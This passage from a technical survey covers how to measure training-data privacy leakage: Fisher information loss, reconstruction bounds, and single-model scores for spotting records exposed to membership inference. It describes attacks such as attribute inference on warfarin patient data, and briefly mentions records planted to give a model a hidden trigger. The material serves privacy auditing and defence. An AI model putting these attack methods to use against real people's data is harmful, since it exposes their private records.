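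Fisher information adds up over independent releases. If the statistician published the mean four times with fresh noise, η would double to 0.4 and the lowest standard deviation would halve to 2.5. Further calculations on the published numbers cannot increase η.

### Linear and logistic regression

A regression model's parameters w minimise the total loss on the training data plus a penalty (nλ/2)‖w‖², which keeps them small. At the minimum, the gradient is zero. A small change to one record disturbs this balance, and the parameters move until the gradient is zero again. How far they move depends on the curvature of the total loss, which the Hessian matrix H describes:

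J = −H⁻¹ · ∂²ℓ / ∂w ∂(x, y)

where ℓ is the loss on the record with features x and label y. For linear regression with a loss of ½(wᵀx − y)², the calculation goes as follows:

1. Fit the model to get w.
2. Calculate H = Σ x xᵀ + nλI, summing over all records (I is the identity matrix), and invert it.
3. For the record in question, calculate the prediction error e = wᵀx − y.
4. Build the matrix [x wᵀ + e·I, −x], with one column for each feature and a last column for the label.
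5. Multiply it by −H⁻¹, find the largest singular value and divide by σ.

Logistic regression predicts the probability s = 1 / (1 + exp(−wᵀx)) that a label is 1. Its Hessian is Σ s(1 − s) x xᵀ + nλI, and the matrix in step 4 becomes [s(1 − s) x wᵀ + (s − y)·I, −x].

With one feature and no penalty, the model is a line through the origin and H is the sum of the squared x values. Suppose that sum is 100, the fitted slope is 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. A record with x = 3 and y = 1.5 lies on the line. Its Jacobian entries are −0.015 for x and 0.03 for y, so ‖J‖ is 0.0335 and η is 3.35.

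The Hessian is the same for every record, so the evaluator inverts it only once. After that, each record takes on the order of k³ operations. The matrix for a whole data set is much larger, with about 70 billion entries for 12,665 records and 20 features.

### Experiments on images and personal records

Hannun and colleagues trained models to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones (12,665 images from MNIST, a standard collection of digits) and planes from cars (10,000 images from CIFAR-10). They scaled each image to a length of at most 1 and reduced it to 20 features. They report η for noise with a standard deviation of 1:

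| Model | Images | Mean η (± standard deviation) | After reweighting | Test accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Digits | 0.040 ± 0.014 | 0.047 | 100%, 99.8% |
| Logistic | Digits | 0.027 ± 0.012 | 0.024 | 99.8%, 99.7% |
| Linear | Planes and cars | 0.26 ± 0.08 | 0.30 | 79.8%, 80.7% |
| Logistic | Planes and cars | 0.32 ± 0.15 | 0.25 | 79.9%, 79.1% |

These absolute values depend heavily on the noise. At σ = 1, an η of 0.26 means that an unbiased estimate has a standard deviation of at least 3.8, which is too large to be useful for an image with a length of at most 1. At σ = 0.01, η would be 26 and the lower bound would be 0.038. Changing σ does not change the ranking of the records within one fitted model.

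0s had a higher average FIL than 1s, and cars a higher average than planes. The least exposed images were very typical 1s and small planes against blue sky, while the most exposed were unusual. The most exposed examples also differed between models. Only 24 of the 100 digits with the highest FIL under linear regression were also in the top 100 under logistic regression, and for planes and cars the overlap was 34.

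Among 2,000 digits, every digit with a low FIL also had a low loss, but some with a low loss did not have a low FIL. The record with x = 3 and y = 1.5 shows why. The model predicts it perfectly, but it strongly influences the slope because x is far from zero. A developer who searched for exposed records by loss alone would miss it.

Hannun and colleagues also developed a reweighting method to give all records the same FIL. It starts with equal weights, fits the model and adds noise. It then calculates each record's η, divides the record's weight by that η, rescales the weights to sum to n, and fits again. After a few rounds, the standard deviation of η across records was close to zero, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Average leakage rose for linear regression and fell for logistic regression, so some records probably become more exposed. The formula also appears to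 treat the weights as fixed, although they depend on the data, so it may miss some leakage.

**Inferring a hidden attribute.** To test whether FIL predicts the success of real attacks, the researchers used medical data on 4,819 patients who take warfarin, a blood thinner. They trained a model on 80% of the patients to predict the right dose. The attacker knew everything except which of three variants of the VKORC1 gene one patient had. The attacker refitted the model with each variant and chose the variant that gave parameters closest to the released model's. A weaker attacker saw only the model's predictions and some of its performance statistics.

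Both attacks became less accurate as the average FIL fell. With enough noise to reduce it to about 0.001, the attacks failed and the dose predictions were hardly worse. The stronger attack's accuracy followed FIL more closely. On this data and on US income data, where the attacker had to infer whether someone was married, the tenth of records with the highest FIL was initially much more vulnerable than the tenth with the lowest. Reweighting made the difference much smaller after two rounds and almost eliminated it after ten. FIL therefore indicates vulnerability to attribute inference, at least for simple models with noise added at the end.

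### Contents and presence

FIL can be the same for two records whose membership risks are very different. Suppose the attacker knows the other 99 values in the published mean and wants to know whether one more value was in the data. Without it, the mean would be the mean m of the other 99. Including a value x moves the mean by (x − m)/100. Dividing by the noise gives the separation between the IN and OUT curves:

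d = |x − m| / (100 × 0.05) = |x − m| / 5

| Distance from the mean of the others | FIL | Lowest standard deviation of an unbiased estimate | Separation d | Best ASR | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.2 | 54% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 5 | 2 | 84% | 37% |
| 20 | 0.2 | 5 | 4 | 97.7% | 95% |

The value at distance 10 has the same membership risk as record A. FIL is the same for all three because they all influence the mean at the same rate. FIL measures how much the output changes when a record's contents change slightly, while d measures how much it changes when the record is removed.

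The ASR also depends on what the attacker knows about the other values. Azize and Basu analyse an attacker who knows only the distribution of the values, so random variation in the other 99 also hides the record. If those values have a standard deviation of 2, the separation for the value at distance 20 falls from 4 to about 0.97, and the ASR falls to 69%. FIL stays at 0.2 because its definition assumes an attacker who knows the rest of the data.

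The line through the origin shows how a record's FIL and membership risk can differ in a fitted model. The separation again assumes an attacker who knows all the other records:

| x | y | Prediction error | FIL | Separation d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.12 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.80 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.35 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 3 | 5.41 | 9.89 |

Removing a record that lies exactly on the line does not change the slope, so an attacker cannot detect its presence. Changing its label slightly would change the slope, so its FIL is above zero. The record at x = 3, y = 1.5 has the second-highest FIL and no membership risk.

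FIL and membership risk tend to rise together when records differ mainly in how much they influence the fitted parameters. Records far from the rest of the data have more influence, which raises both measures unless the model already predicts the record well. If the parameters change in proportion to the record and only one number is unknown, d equals η times the distance to a neutral value, whose presence would not change the parameters. For the published mean, the neutral value is m. Records at similar distances from the neutral value should rank similarly on both measures.

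The difference between membership inference and reconstruction also shrinks when the attacker can list all the possible contents of a record. An attacker who knows everything about a patient except one gene variant can run a membership test on each possible version of the record. Levi and Dagan (2026) prove a theorem based on this idea in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*. The attacker draws n²/δ candidate records, n of which are picked at random as training data, and tests every candidate. If the test's false positive rate is on the order of δ²/n², there is a probability close to 1 − δ that every flagged candidate is a training record. The share of training records flagged is roughly the test's true positive rate.

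With 1,000 training records and δ = 0.01, there are 100 million candidates, and that false positive rate has to be around one in ten billion. Under the theorem, the attacker can also design the data distribution. Levi and Dagan note that membership inference does not imply reconstruction in general. Their result therefore matters most for records with few possible contents.

### FIL for DP-SGD and the link to Rényi differential privacy

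Hannun and colleagues covered only models with noise added after training. Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, extended FIL to DP-SGD, which adds noise at every training step. One of their reasons is that a limit on reconstruction can be useful even when a limit on membership inference is not. For example, at ε = 2, differential privacy still allows an attacker to guess membership correctly 88% of the time.

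For each training run, their method works as follows:

1. When a record is in the batch, calculate how its clipped gradient changes with each number in the record.
2. Multiply the transpose of this Jacobian by the Jacobian and divide by the variance of the noise, as for a single release. A record outside the batch contributes nothing at that step.
3. Multiply by κ = q / (q + (1 − q)e^(−ε)), where q is the share of records in each batch and ε is the privacy parameter of one step. This accounts for the attacker not knowing which records were in the batch.
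4. Add up the results of all steps, and average over several training runs.

The total is an upper limit on the Fisher information in the final model. If each batch holds 1% of the records and ε = 1, κ is about 0.027. Guo and colleagues summarise the matrix by its average diagonal entry, which they call dFIL. The average squared error of an unbiased reconstruction is at least 1/dFIL per feature. They use "FIL" for η² rather than η, so the published mean would have an FIL of 0.04 in their notation.

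Guo and colleagues derived a second limit from Rényi differential privacy, a variant that researchers use to add up privacy loss over many training steps. It limits the Rényi divergence between the outputs P and Q of training on any two data sets that differ in one record. The version they use has order 2:

D₂(P ‖ Q) = log E_{o∼Q}[(P(o) / Q(o))²] ≤ ε

The related chi-squared divergence is e^(D₂) − 1. Fisher information is the limit of this divergence divided by the square of the change to the record, as that change approaches zero. FIL therefore covers small changes to the actual record, while Rényi differential privacy covers every possible change to a record.

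A classical bound by Hammersley, Chapman and Robbins, which compares two distinct values of an unknown quantity, converts the Rényi guarantee into a limit on reconstruction. Any value within a range of length R has another value at least R/2 away from it, so the squared error of an unbiased estimate is at least

(R/2)² / (e^ε − 1)

For values between 0 and 100 and ε = 2, the bound is 391, or a standard deviation of about 20. The bound quickly becomes useless as ε grows. If the values in the published mean can lie between 0 and 100, changing one of them can move the mean by 1, which is 20 times the standard deviation of the noise. The Rényi divergence is then 400 and the bound is practically zero, although the best unbiased estimate has a standard deviation of 5.

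The limits also differed in experiments. For a logistic regression model that distinguished zeros from ones with 99.95% accuracy, the Rényi limit on the squared error per pixel was 0.02, with pixel values between 0 and 1, while the FIL limits were above 1 for every image. For neural networks trained on all ten digits, accuracy could reach 97% before the FIL limit for the most exposed image fell below 1, compared with 95% for the Rényi limit. On CIFAR-10, the FIL limit was at least 0.1 at an accuracy of 64%.

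Guo and colleagues also attacked a logistic regression model with almost no noise 10,000 times. The attack reconstructed the images with the highest dFIL most easily and failed on those with the lowest, so dFIL ranked the images well. But the attack's error on some images was below the limit. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because the attack is strongly biased on images that are hard to reconstruct, and the limit doesn't cover biased attacks.

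Clipping can also lower a record's FIL without removing its membership risk. Suppose a model has one parameter and a record's gradient is far above the clipping limit. Clipping reduces the gradient to plus or minus the limit, so small changes to the record don't change the update, and the record's FIL for that step is zero. Including the record still shifts the sum of gradients by the full limit. A low FIL in DP-SGD is therefore not evidence that membership risk is low.

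### Attackers with prior knowledge

Real attackers are rarely unbiased, because they usually know something about the data. In the example of the published mean, suppose the attacker knows that the values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. Guessing the centre of that distribution and ignoring the published number gives a typical error of 2, below the supposed limit of 5. Bias can therefore reduce the squared error of a single number when its value is close to the guess, although Hannun and colleagues write that it cannot. They do acknowledge that an attacker can beat the limit when several numbers are unknown.

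*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) makes the same objection to the image experiments. An attacker who sets every pixel to 0.5, without looking at the model, has a squared error of at most 0.25, yet Guo and colleagues describe a squared error of 1 as perfect privacy. A limit above 1 therefore doesn't show that an image is safe.

Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, replace the Cramér-Rao bound with the van Trees inequality, which covers every attacker:

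average squared error ≥ 1 / (average dFIL + prior information)

The prior information measures how much the attacker knows from the data distribution alone. For a normal distribution, it is one divided by the variance, which is 0.25 in the example. The squared error is therefore at least 1 / (0.04 + 0.25) = 3.45, a typical error of 1.86. The published mean reveals little, because it can reduce the attacker's typical error only from 2 to 1.86. If the standard deviation were 50, the minimum typical error would be 4.97, almost the same as for an unbiased attacker. FIL is therefore best understood as what a release adds to the attacker's knowledge, and 1/η is a realistic error only when the attacker knows little beforehand.

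The van Trees limit holds only on average over records drawn from the population. Maeng and colleagues explain that it can't hold for each fixed record, because an attack could always output that record without looking at anything. Extending the guarantee to informed attackers therefore means giving up a guarantee for one particular person. When the distribution is unknown, the prior information has to be estimated from a sample. If the estimate is too low, the limit is wrong, so the researchers recommend treating it as a guideline in such cases.

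*A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (2026) also covers biased attackers. It proves a minimum expected error for any reconstruction method under a variant of differential privacy related to Rényi differential privacy. Bourne and Allison calculate how many bits of information DP-SGD can reveal about a record and estimate how unpredictable the records are. They then limit the attacker's accuracy using rate-distortion theory, which gives the smallest possible error for a description of limited length. For a model trained on photographs of faces with ε = 16, the typical error per pixel was at least 51% of the error of the best guess without the model. The model's accuracy was 96.1%, one percentage point below a model trained without privacy. At ε = 8, the minimum error was between 68% and 75% of the error of the best guess on four image collections. These limits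 are also averages over the population, so they don't rule out an accurate reconstruction of one unusual face.

The unbiased version is still in use. *Modulated learning for private and distributed regression with just a single sample* (2026) applies the Cramér-Rao bound to what an attacker can learn from one participant's message. *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* (2025) uses 1/dFIL as a privacy measure for inputs that a device partly processes before sending them to a server.

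### Noise, smoothness and computation

A model trained without added noise has no usable FIL. If training is deterministic, the same data always produce the same parameters, so there is no density to differentiate. As the noise shrinks towards zero, η grows without limit. Random starting weights and batch order make neural network training random, but nobody can write down the resulting density. Record A comes from a classifier trained without added noise, so it has membership figures but no FIL. For regression models, an evaluator can still calculate ‖J‖, as Hannun and colleagues did by setting σ to 1, and use it to rank records.

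Fisher information also requires smooth functions, but common network components such as the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, have sharp corners. Guo and colleagues replaced ReLU with the smooth function tanh and smoothed the clipping step, so their FIL values describe a slightly different network from the one a developer might otherwise train. *Guarantees of confidentiality via Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins bounds* (2024) avoids the problem by comparing distinct inputs rather than taking derivatives. Its bounds always exist, but they were weak on one of the data sets tested with standard image classifiers.

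The Jacobian is the main computational obstacle for neural networks. For a network with one million parameters and CIFAR-10 images of 3,072 numbers each, it has about three billion entries per record at every step. Guo and colleagues avoid storing it by calculating one column at a time, and they estimate the average from 50 randomly chosen columns per step. They say the calculation is still much more demanding than ordinary privacy accounting, and that this is an obstacle to using FIL on larger models.

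Evaluators should also keep FIL values for individual records confidential. Guo and colleagues point out that the values depend on the training data, so publishing them would leak information too.

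## Score examples from one trained model

Measuring record A's attack success rate (ASR) takes many training runs, which is feasible for small models. Dorseuil and colleagues spent 13 GPU-hours training 200 shadow models on CIFAR-10, and 143 GPU-hours on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. But exposure depends on the architecture and the training settings, so a team comparing 20 versions of a model would have to train 4,000 shadow models. For a very large model, even one extra training run may be impractical.

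Several research groups have therefore tried to score records using only what a single training run produces. A developer mainly needs such a score to produce a short list of the most exposed records, which they can then inspect or audit properly with shadow models. The score doesn't have to reproduce every record's ASR, because most are close to 50%, where the differences are largely noise.

To test a score, researchers compare its short list with the results of an attack that uses shadow models. Recall is the share of exposed records that appear on the short list, and precision is the share of the short list that is exposed. Papers define "exposed" differently. Dorseuil and colleagues count the 1% of records with the highest ASR over 200 models as exposed. Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, count the records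 that the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) detects in one model at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A record can be exposed under one definition but not the other, so the two groups' success figures are not comparable.

### Loss and gradient norm

The simplest score is the finished model's loss on the record. Evaluators rank records from highest loss to lowest, because a record the model still predicts badly after training is probably unusual. The loss attack by Yeom and colleagues uses loss in the opposite direction, guessing "member" when the loss is low.

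Record A shows the weakness of this score. A typical model trained on it gives the correct class 95% confidence, a loss of 0.05. An easy record can have the same loss but leak nothing, because it gets 95% confidence whether or not the model trained on it. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* describes the same problem in image classifiers, where the members that LiRA identified most clearly had a low loss in the target model and a high loss in models trained without them. As a model memorises unusual records more thoroughly, its final loss distinguishes them less from easy ones.

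The gradient norm is the length of the gradient of the record's loss, so it measures how strongly one more training step on the record would change the model. Pollock and colleagues compared it with the loss on a CIFAR-10 network that classified more than 99% of its training pictures correctly. LiRA recognised 2,435 of the 25,000 members, or 9.7%. It recognised 21% of the 250 members with the highest loss and 20% of the 250 with the highest gradient norm. Both scores are better than picking at random, but LiRA did not recognise about four in five of the members they selected.

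Leemann, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2024) had compared many such predictors in *Is My Data Safe?*, including the loss, the gradients and the curvature of the loss. According to Pollock and colleagues, that study found that the final loss predicted attack success best. The two results are compatible because the final loss could be the best of these predictors and still be a weak one.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning*, looked for properties of a record that correlate with its exposure. They trained image classifiers for 400 epochs (passes through the training data) and ran LiRA on copies of the models saved every 10 epochs. A record's exposure had almost no correlation with its gradient norm, but a strong one with the number of training steps before the model reliably classified the record correctly. The strongest correlation was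 with epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that more data would remove. In the largest network, the correlation between epistemic uncertainty and the speed at which records became exposed reached 0.916. However, evaluators usually estimate epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement between several models, so they can't always get it from one. The attack also used only 20 shadow models, so each record's measured exposure is rather coarse.

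The finding about gradients seems to contradict Dorseuil and colleagues, who measured a rank correlation of 0.81 between gradient norm and ASR on CIFAR-10, but their network trained for only 25 epochs. After 400 epochs, the gradients of most training records are probably close to zero, and a few large values can dominate an ordinary correlation. Pollock and colleagues also cite Tobaben and colleagues, who found a strong correlation between exposure and the gradient norm averaged over all of training. The gradient norm may therefore be informative during training but lose most of its value by the end.

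A second model can supply some of the missing comparison. Bai, Hu and colleagues, in *RMR*, approximate the probability that a record is a member as

σ(loss without the record − loss in the target model), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A record with a loss of 3 when the model is not trained on it and 0.05 when it is gets σ(2.95) = 95%. Measuring the loss without training on a record would require retraining for every record, so the method instead compares the target model's loss with that of another model trained on the same data, such as a rejected candidate. This shows which of the two models leaks more about a record. If both have memorised it, the difference is close to zero and the record wrongly appears low-risk.

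### The loss during training

Pollock and colleagues noticed that the loss history can separate easy records from memorised ones. A model learns an easy record within a few epochs, but an unusual one keeps a high loss until the model memorises it. Their score, the loss trace interquartile range (LT-IQR), measures how widely a record's loss varied:

1. After each epoch, save the model's loss on every training record.
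2. At the end of training, sort each record's saved losses.
3. Subtract the value a quarter of the way up the sorted list from the value three quarters of the way up.

Three invented records with five epochs of training show the effect:

| Record | Loss after each epoch | Final loss | LT-IQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Unusual, memorised late | 2.5, 2.2, 1.8, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
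| Never learned | 2.5, 2.4, 2.4, 2.3, 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.1 |

The final loss would put the third record first, although the model has barely learned anything from it. LT-IQR puts the memorised record first.

Pollock and colleagues checked this reasoning on CIFAR-10 with two groups of 100 pictures that still had a high loss at epoch 11. LiRA recognised 29% of the pictures in the group whose loss later fell almost to zero, and 12% in the group whose loss stayed fairly high.

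LT-IQR did far better than any score computed from the finished model. Of the 250 CIFAR-10 members with the highest LT-IQR, 92% were vulnerable. This precision was 97% on CIFAR-100, 94% on CINIC-10 (a larger collection with the same classes as CIFAR-10) and 79% for a smaller network on CIFAR-10. Extending the list to 1,250 members lowered precision to 76% and raised recall from 9% to 39%. Some attacks that train extra models did no better than LT-IQR. Pollock and colleagues also compared the methods by counting a record as vulnerable if any of three attacks identified it as a member. Precision among the 250 highest scores was then 93% for LT-IQR, 96% for the robust membership inference attack (RMIA) with two shadow models, and 74% for attack R with eight shadow models.

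Using the interquartile range matters little. On CIFAR-10, the average loss over all epochs had a precision of 91% and the slope of a straight line fitted to the losses had 89%, but the highest single loss had only 42%. The average would also rank the never-learned record in the table highly, so it probably works only because these networks learned nearly all of their training data.

Saving the losses adds almost no training time. An epoch took 20.9 seconds without it and 21.1 seconds with it. If training uses randomly altered copies of the pictures, the developer needs an extra pass over the original pictures to get comparable losses, which adds about 20%. The developer has to plan to save the losses before training starts, or train again. Anyone who receives only the finished model can't compute the score. All the tests used image classifiers trained for 100 epochs, and a language model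 that reads each passage once would not produce a series of losses for each passage.

### Shapley values

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2021), in *SHAPR*, score a record by how much it helps the model classify other records. They reason that a model has probably memorised the records that contribute most to its accuracy. Their measure comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides the result of a team effort fairly among the participants. Each participant gets the average change in the result when they join, over all possible teams of the others. For a training record z among n records, with U(S) the accuracy on test data after training on a subset S,

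φ(z) = (1/n) · Σ over S without z of [U(S ∪ {z}) − U(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size, so every size counts equally. Calculating this directly would take a model for every subset. Duddu and colleagues replace the network with a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses the trained network's outputs. It labels a test record by a vote among the K training records with the most similar outputs, where K is 5. A known recursion then gives the exact values:

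1. For one test record, sort the training records from nearest to furthest.
2. Give the furthest record 1/n if its label matches the test record's label, and 0 otherwise.
3. Work inwards. Record i gets the value of record i + 1, plus (m_i − m_(i+1)) / K · min(K, i) / i, where m is 1 for a matching label and 0 for any other.
4. Repeat for every test record and add up the values.

For example, take K = 1 and three training records, of which the nearest and the furthest have the right label. The furthest gets 1/3. The middle one gets 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, which is negative because this record sometimes causes a wrong prediction. The nearest gets −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. The values add up to 1 because the classifier labels this test record correctly.

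Duddu and colleagues classify records with a score above zero as vulnerable. They compared these classifications with LiRA's on ten data sets, using fully connected networks. Recall was between 89% and 100%, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.64 and 0.99. On every data set the average F1 score was higher than for Song and Mittal's privacy risk score. Calculating the scores took between 2 and 92 minutes on a desktop processor. On a sample of 100 records, it was about 100 times faster than retraining without each record in turn.

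A threshold of zero easily gives high recall if most records score above it. On the credit card data, a recall of 99% and an F1 score of 0.64 imply that LiRA agreed with only about half of the positive verdicts. The test also gives little evidence about whether the highest scores belong to the most exposed records.

SHAPr has a more serious problem with unusual records. It may describe typical records well, but it is a doubtful way to find the few most exposed ones. Duddu and colleagues argue that a record with a negative score is hard for the model to learn and therefore hard to recognise as a member. But the most exposed CIFAR-10 pictures in the experiments by Aerni and colleagues included mislabelled ones, which mislead the nearest-neighbour classifier and should tend to get negative scores. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge a similar case, in which an attacker plants records to make the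 model react to a hidden trigger. The model memorises these records, yet their scores are low.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if a record were missing, without retraining the model. Duddu and colleagues tried them as a privacy score and found a recall of only 30% to 79% when measured against an attack that uses the entropy of the model's predictions. However, they measured each record's average influence on the test records, whereas LiRA uses the change in the model's prediction for the record itself.

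Dorseuil and colleagues estimate that change in the record's own loss. They start with linear regression, where they can calculate it exactly. If X is the table of all training features and x the features of one record, the record's leverage is

h = xᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ x

It lies between 0 and 1 and shows how strongly the record pulls the fit towards itself. If the model's error on the record is e_out without training on it, training reduces the error to

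e_in = (1 − h) · e_out

The squared loss therefore drops by a factor of (1 − h)².

To find out which records are exposed in general, Dorseuil and colleagues fix one record and draw the other n − 1 at random. The features of the others follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and their labels follow a linear rule plus noise with standard deviation σ. Two properties of the fixed record then determine its exposure. Its population leverage h̄ = xᵀΣ⁻¹x is its squared distance from the centre of the data, measured relative to the data's own spread. Its structural error ε is the distance between its label and the true linear rule (this ε has nothing to do with differential privacy). With p features, the expected difference between the loss without and with training on the record is approximately

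2ε²h̄ / (n − p)

The formula follows from the error reduction above. For small h, training on the example lowers its loss by about 2h times the loss without training on it. In a large data set, h is close to h̄ / (n − p), and the loss without training on the example is close to ε².

In a dataset of 1,000 records with 10 features and noise with a standard deviation of 1, a typical record has a population leverage of 10. With a structural error of 1, its expected gap is 0.02. An outlier with a leverage of 40 and an error of 3 has a gap of about 0.7, 36 times as large. If the outlier lay exactly on the true line, its gap would be tiny despite its leverage.

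In this model the gap also determines the separation d between the IN and OUT curves. Random variation in the other records gives the error a standard deviation of about σ√(h̄ / (n − p)), and training on the record shifts the error by about ε · h̄ / (n − p). Dividing the shift by the standard deviation gives

d ≈ (|ε| / σ) · √(h̄ / (n − p))

The expected gap is then 2σ²d², so ranking records by it gives the same order as ranking them by d. The typical record has a d of 0.10 and an ASR of 52%, while the outlier has a d of 0.60 and an ASR of 62%.

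### Two estimates from one model

Other models have no exact formula, so Dorseuil and colleagues use two approximations. Let g be the gradient of the record's loss at the trained parameters, H_i the record's own Hessian (the curvature of its loss), and H the sum of the Hessians of all training records. Without the record, the parameters would move by about H⁻¹g. Multiplying this movement by the gradient gives the rise in the record's loss:

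influence estimate = gᵀ H⁻¹ g

Newton-step estimate = gᵀ (H − H_i)⁻¹ g

The Newton step also subtracts the record's own curvature from the total, because the total would not include it if the model were trained without the record. For linear regression, the estimate is 2e²h without this correction and 2e²h / (1 − h) with it, where e is the error after training. The true gap is e²(2h − h²) / (1 − h)².

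The line through the origin from the previous section, with a slope of 0.5 and a sum of squared x values of 100, gives:

| x | y | Error e | Leverage h | Influence | Newton step | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 3 | 0.09 | 1.62 | 1.78 | 1.87 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.92 | 2.84 |

The record at x = 3, y = 1.5 correctly gets a score of zero, although its Fisher information loss was not zero. The records at x = 1 and x = 7 with an error of 1 have the same prediction loss, but the gap is 140 times as large for the record at x = 7. The influence estimate and the Newton step are both too low for records with high leverage. At h = 0.9, the influence estimate is 2% of the true gap and the Newton step is 18%.

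For a classifier with two classes that gives the correct class a probability p, the influence estimate is

((1 − p) / p) · h

Here h is a weighted leverage, in which each record counts in proportion to p(1 − p), and the Newton step again divides by 1 − h. Suppose a trained model gives 95.3% confidence to both record A, which has a leverage of 0.8, and an easy record, which has a leverage of 0.05. Their losses are identical, but the Newton-step score is 0.20 for record A and 0.003 for the easy record. Record A's typical loss is 0.31 when the model isn't trained on it and 0.05 when it is, so the true gap is about 0.26. The Newton-step score is reasonably close to that, but the influence estimate, 0.04, is much too low.

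In classifiers whose last layer is logistic, or softmax for several classes, the Hessian for that layer's parameters equals their Fisher information matrix. The Fisher information is the average squared gradient when labels occur with the probabilities that the model predicts. With two classes, a record's gradient is (p − y)x, where p is now the predicted probability of label 1 and y is the label. The average of (p − y)² is p(1 − p), so the average squared gradient is p(1 − p)xxᵀ, which is the record's Hessian.

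The influence estimate is thus a squared gradient norm weighted by the inverse of the Fisher information. Unlike a plain gradient norm, which weights all directions equally, it gives less weight to directions in which many other records constrain the parameters and more to directions in which few do.

For a deep network, Dorseuil and colleagues apply the formulas only to the last layer and treat the output of the earlier layers as fixed features:

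1. Train the network once.
2. Save each record's input to the last layer and the predicted probabilities.
3. Add up the last layer's Hessians over all training records and invert the sum.
4. Calculate the influence or Newton-step score of every record and sort the records by it.

Some attacks apply influence functions to the whole network, including one that Suri, Zhang and Evans proposed in *Do Parameters Reveal More Than Loss for Membership Inference?* (2024). Dorseuil and colleagues describe this approach as computationally demanding and fragile. In their CIFAR-10 test, the full-network calculation took more than two hours per model and found fewer of the exposed records than the last-layer calculation, which took 30 seconds.

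### How well leverage scores find exposed records

Dorseuil and colleagues tested the scores on eight combinations of data set and model. For each one they trained 200 shadow models, ran LiRA and calculated every record's ASR. They then scored the training records of 16 further models, using only the model trained on those records. The table shows what percentage of the 1% of records with the highest ASR were among the 5% with the highest scores, averaged over the 16 models. Picking at random would give 5%.

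| Data and model | Loss | Gradient norm | Influence | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 53.7% | 36.8% | 62.2% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 23.5% | 12.3% | 35.2% | 36.8% |
| Blood cell images, linear layer on a pretrained network | 74.3% | 82.3% | 87.1% | 90.4% |
| California house prices, neural network | 52.2% | 22.5% | 75.5% | 74.9% |
| California house prices, ridge regression | 12.3% | 12.3% | 13.2% | 13.3% |
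| Building energy use, neural network | 12.5% | 14.6% | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Film reviews, small BERT, all layers trained | 28.2% | 5.3% | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| Film reviews, larger BERT, only the last layer trained | 10.7% | 7.2% | 8.9% | 8.2% |

Dorseuil and colleagues conclude that their scores beat the loss in seven of eight cases, but the advantage is clear in about four. On the film reviews with the small BERT (a language model) and in the ridge regression, the difference is smaller than the variation between target models. The building dataset is so small that the top 1% contains only seven records, and the results vary by more than 30 percentage points.

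On CIFAR-10, each model trained on 25,000 pictures, so the most exposed 1% contains 250. A developer who inspects the 1,250 pictures with the highest Newton-step scores would find about 157 of those 250 and miss nearly 100. Inspecting the same number by loss would find 134. The results are worse for the 25 most exposed pictures, with only 15% of them among the 25 highest Newton-step scores, compared with 4% for the loss.

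The larger BERT is the only clear failure. Dorseuil and colleagues suspect that the model learned very little, since its training loss hardly fell. If so, few records leak, and the "most exposed 1%" may largely be records whose estimated ASR is high by chance, which no score can identify reliably. The same effect probably explains the low recall for ridge regression, even though the theory fits that model best. With thousands of records and a handful of features, almost every record has tiny leverage. For the most exposed 0.1%, about eight records, recall was 36% with the Newton step and 6% with the loss.

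The scores also did worse than the loss in a ninth test, on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-100. Recall was 22.1% for the loss, 18.6% for the influence estimate and 18.3% for the Newton step. Some of these models classified 99% of their training pictures correctly, and the average ASR over all records was 83%. Once a network fits nearly everything, the remaining error on a memorised record is close to zero, which shrinks the score because it multiplies the leverage by that error. The Hessian of a last layer with 2,048 features and 100 classes also has about 42 billion entries, so Dorseuil and colleagues had to approximate it, and they name the approximation as another possible cause. The poor results on closely fitted networks matter because many image classifiers are trained until they fit their data almost perfectly. The networks that Pollock and colleagues tested also fitted their data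 this closely, but LT-IQR still worked because it uses the losses from before the model had memorised everything.

A model may score a record better if it was not trained on that record. Dorseuil and colleagues adapted their formulas to records outside the training set, where the score for linear regression is 2e²h / (1 + h). On CIFAR-10, the recall of the Newton step rose to 78.8%, and even the plain loss reached 74.6%. On CIFAR-100, recall was 47.8% for the Newton step and 43.2% for the plain loss. A developer could train two models, each on half of the data, and score every record with the model that did not train on it. That takes two training runs instead of one, but still far fewer than 200.

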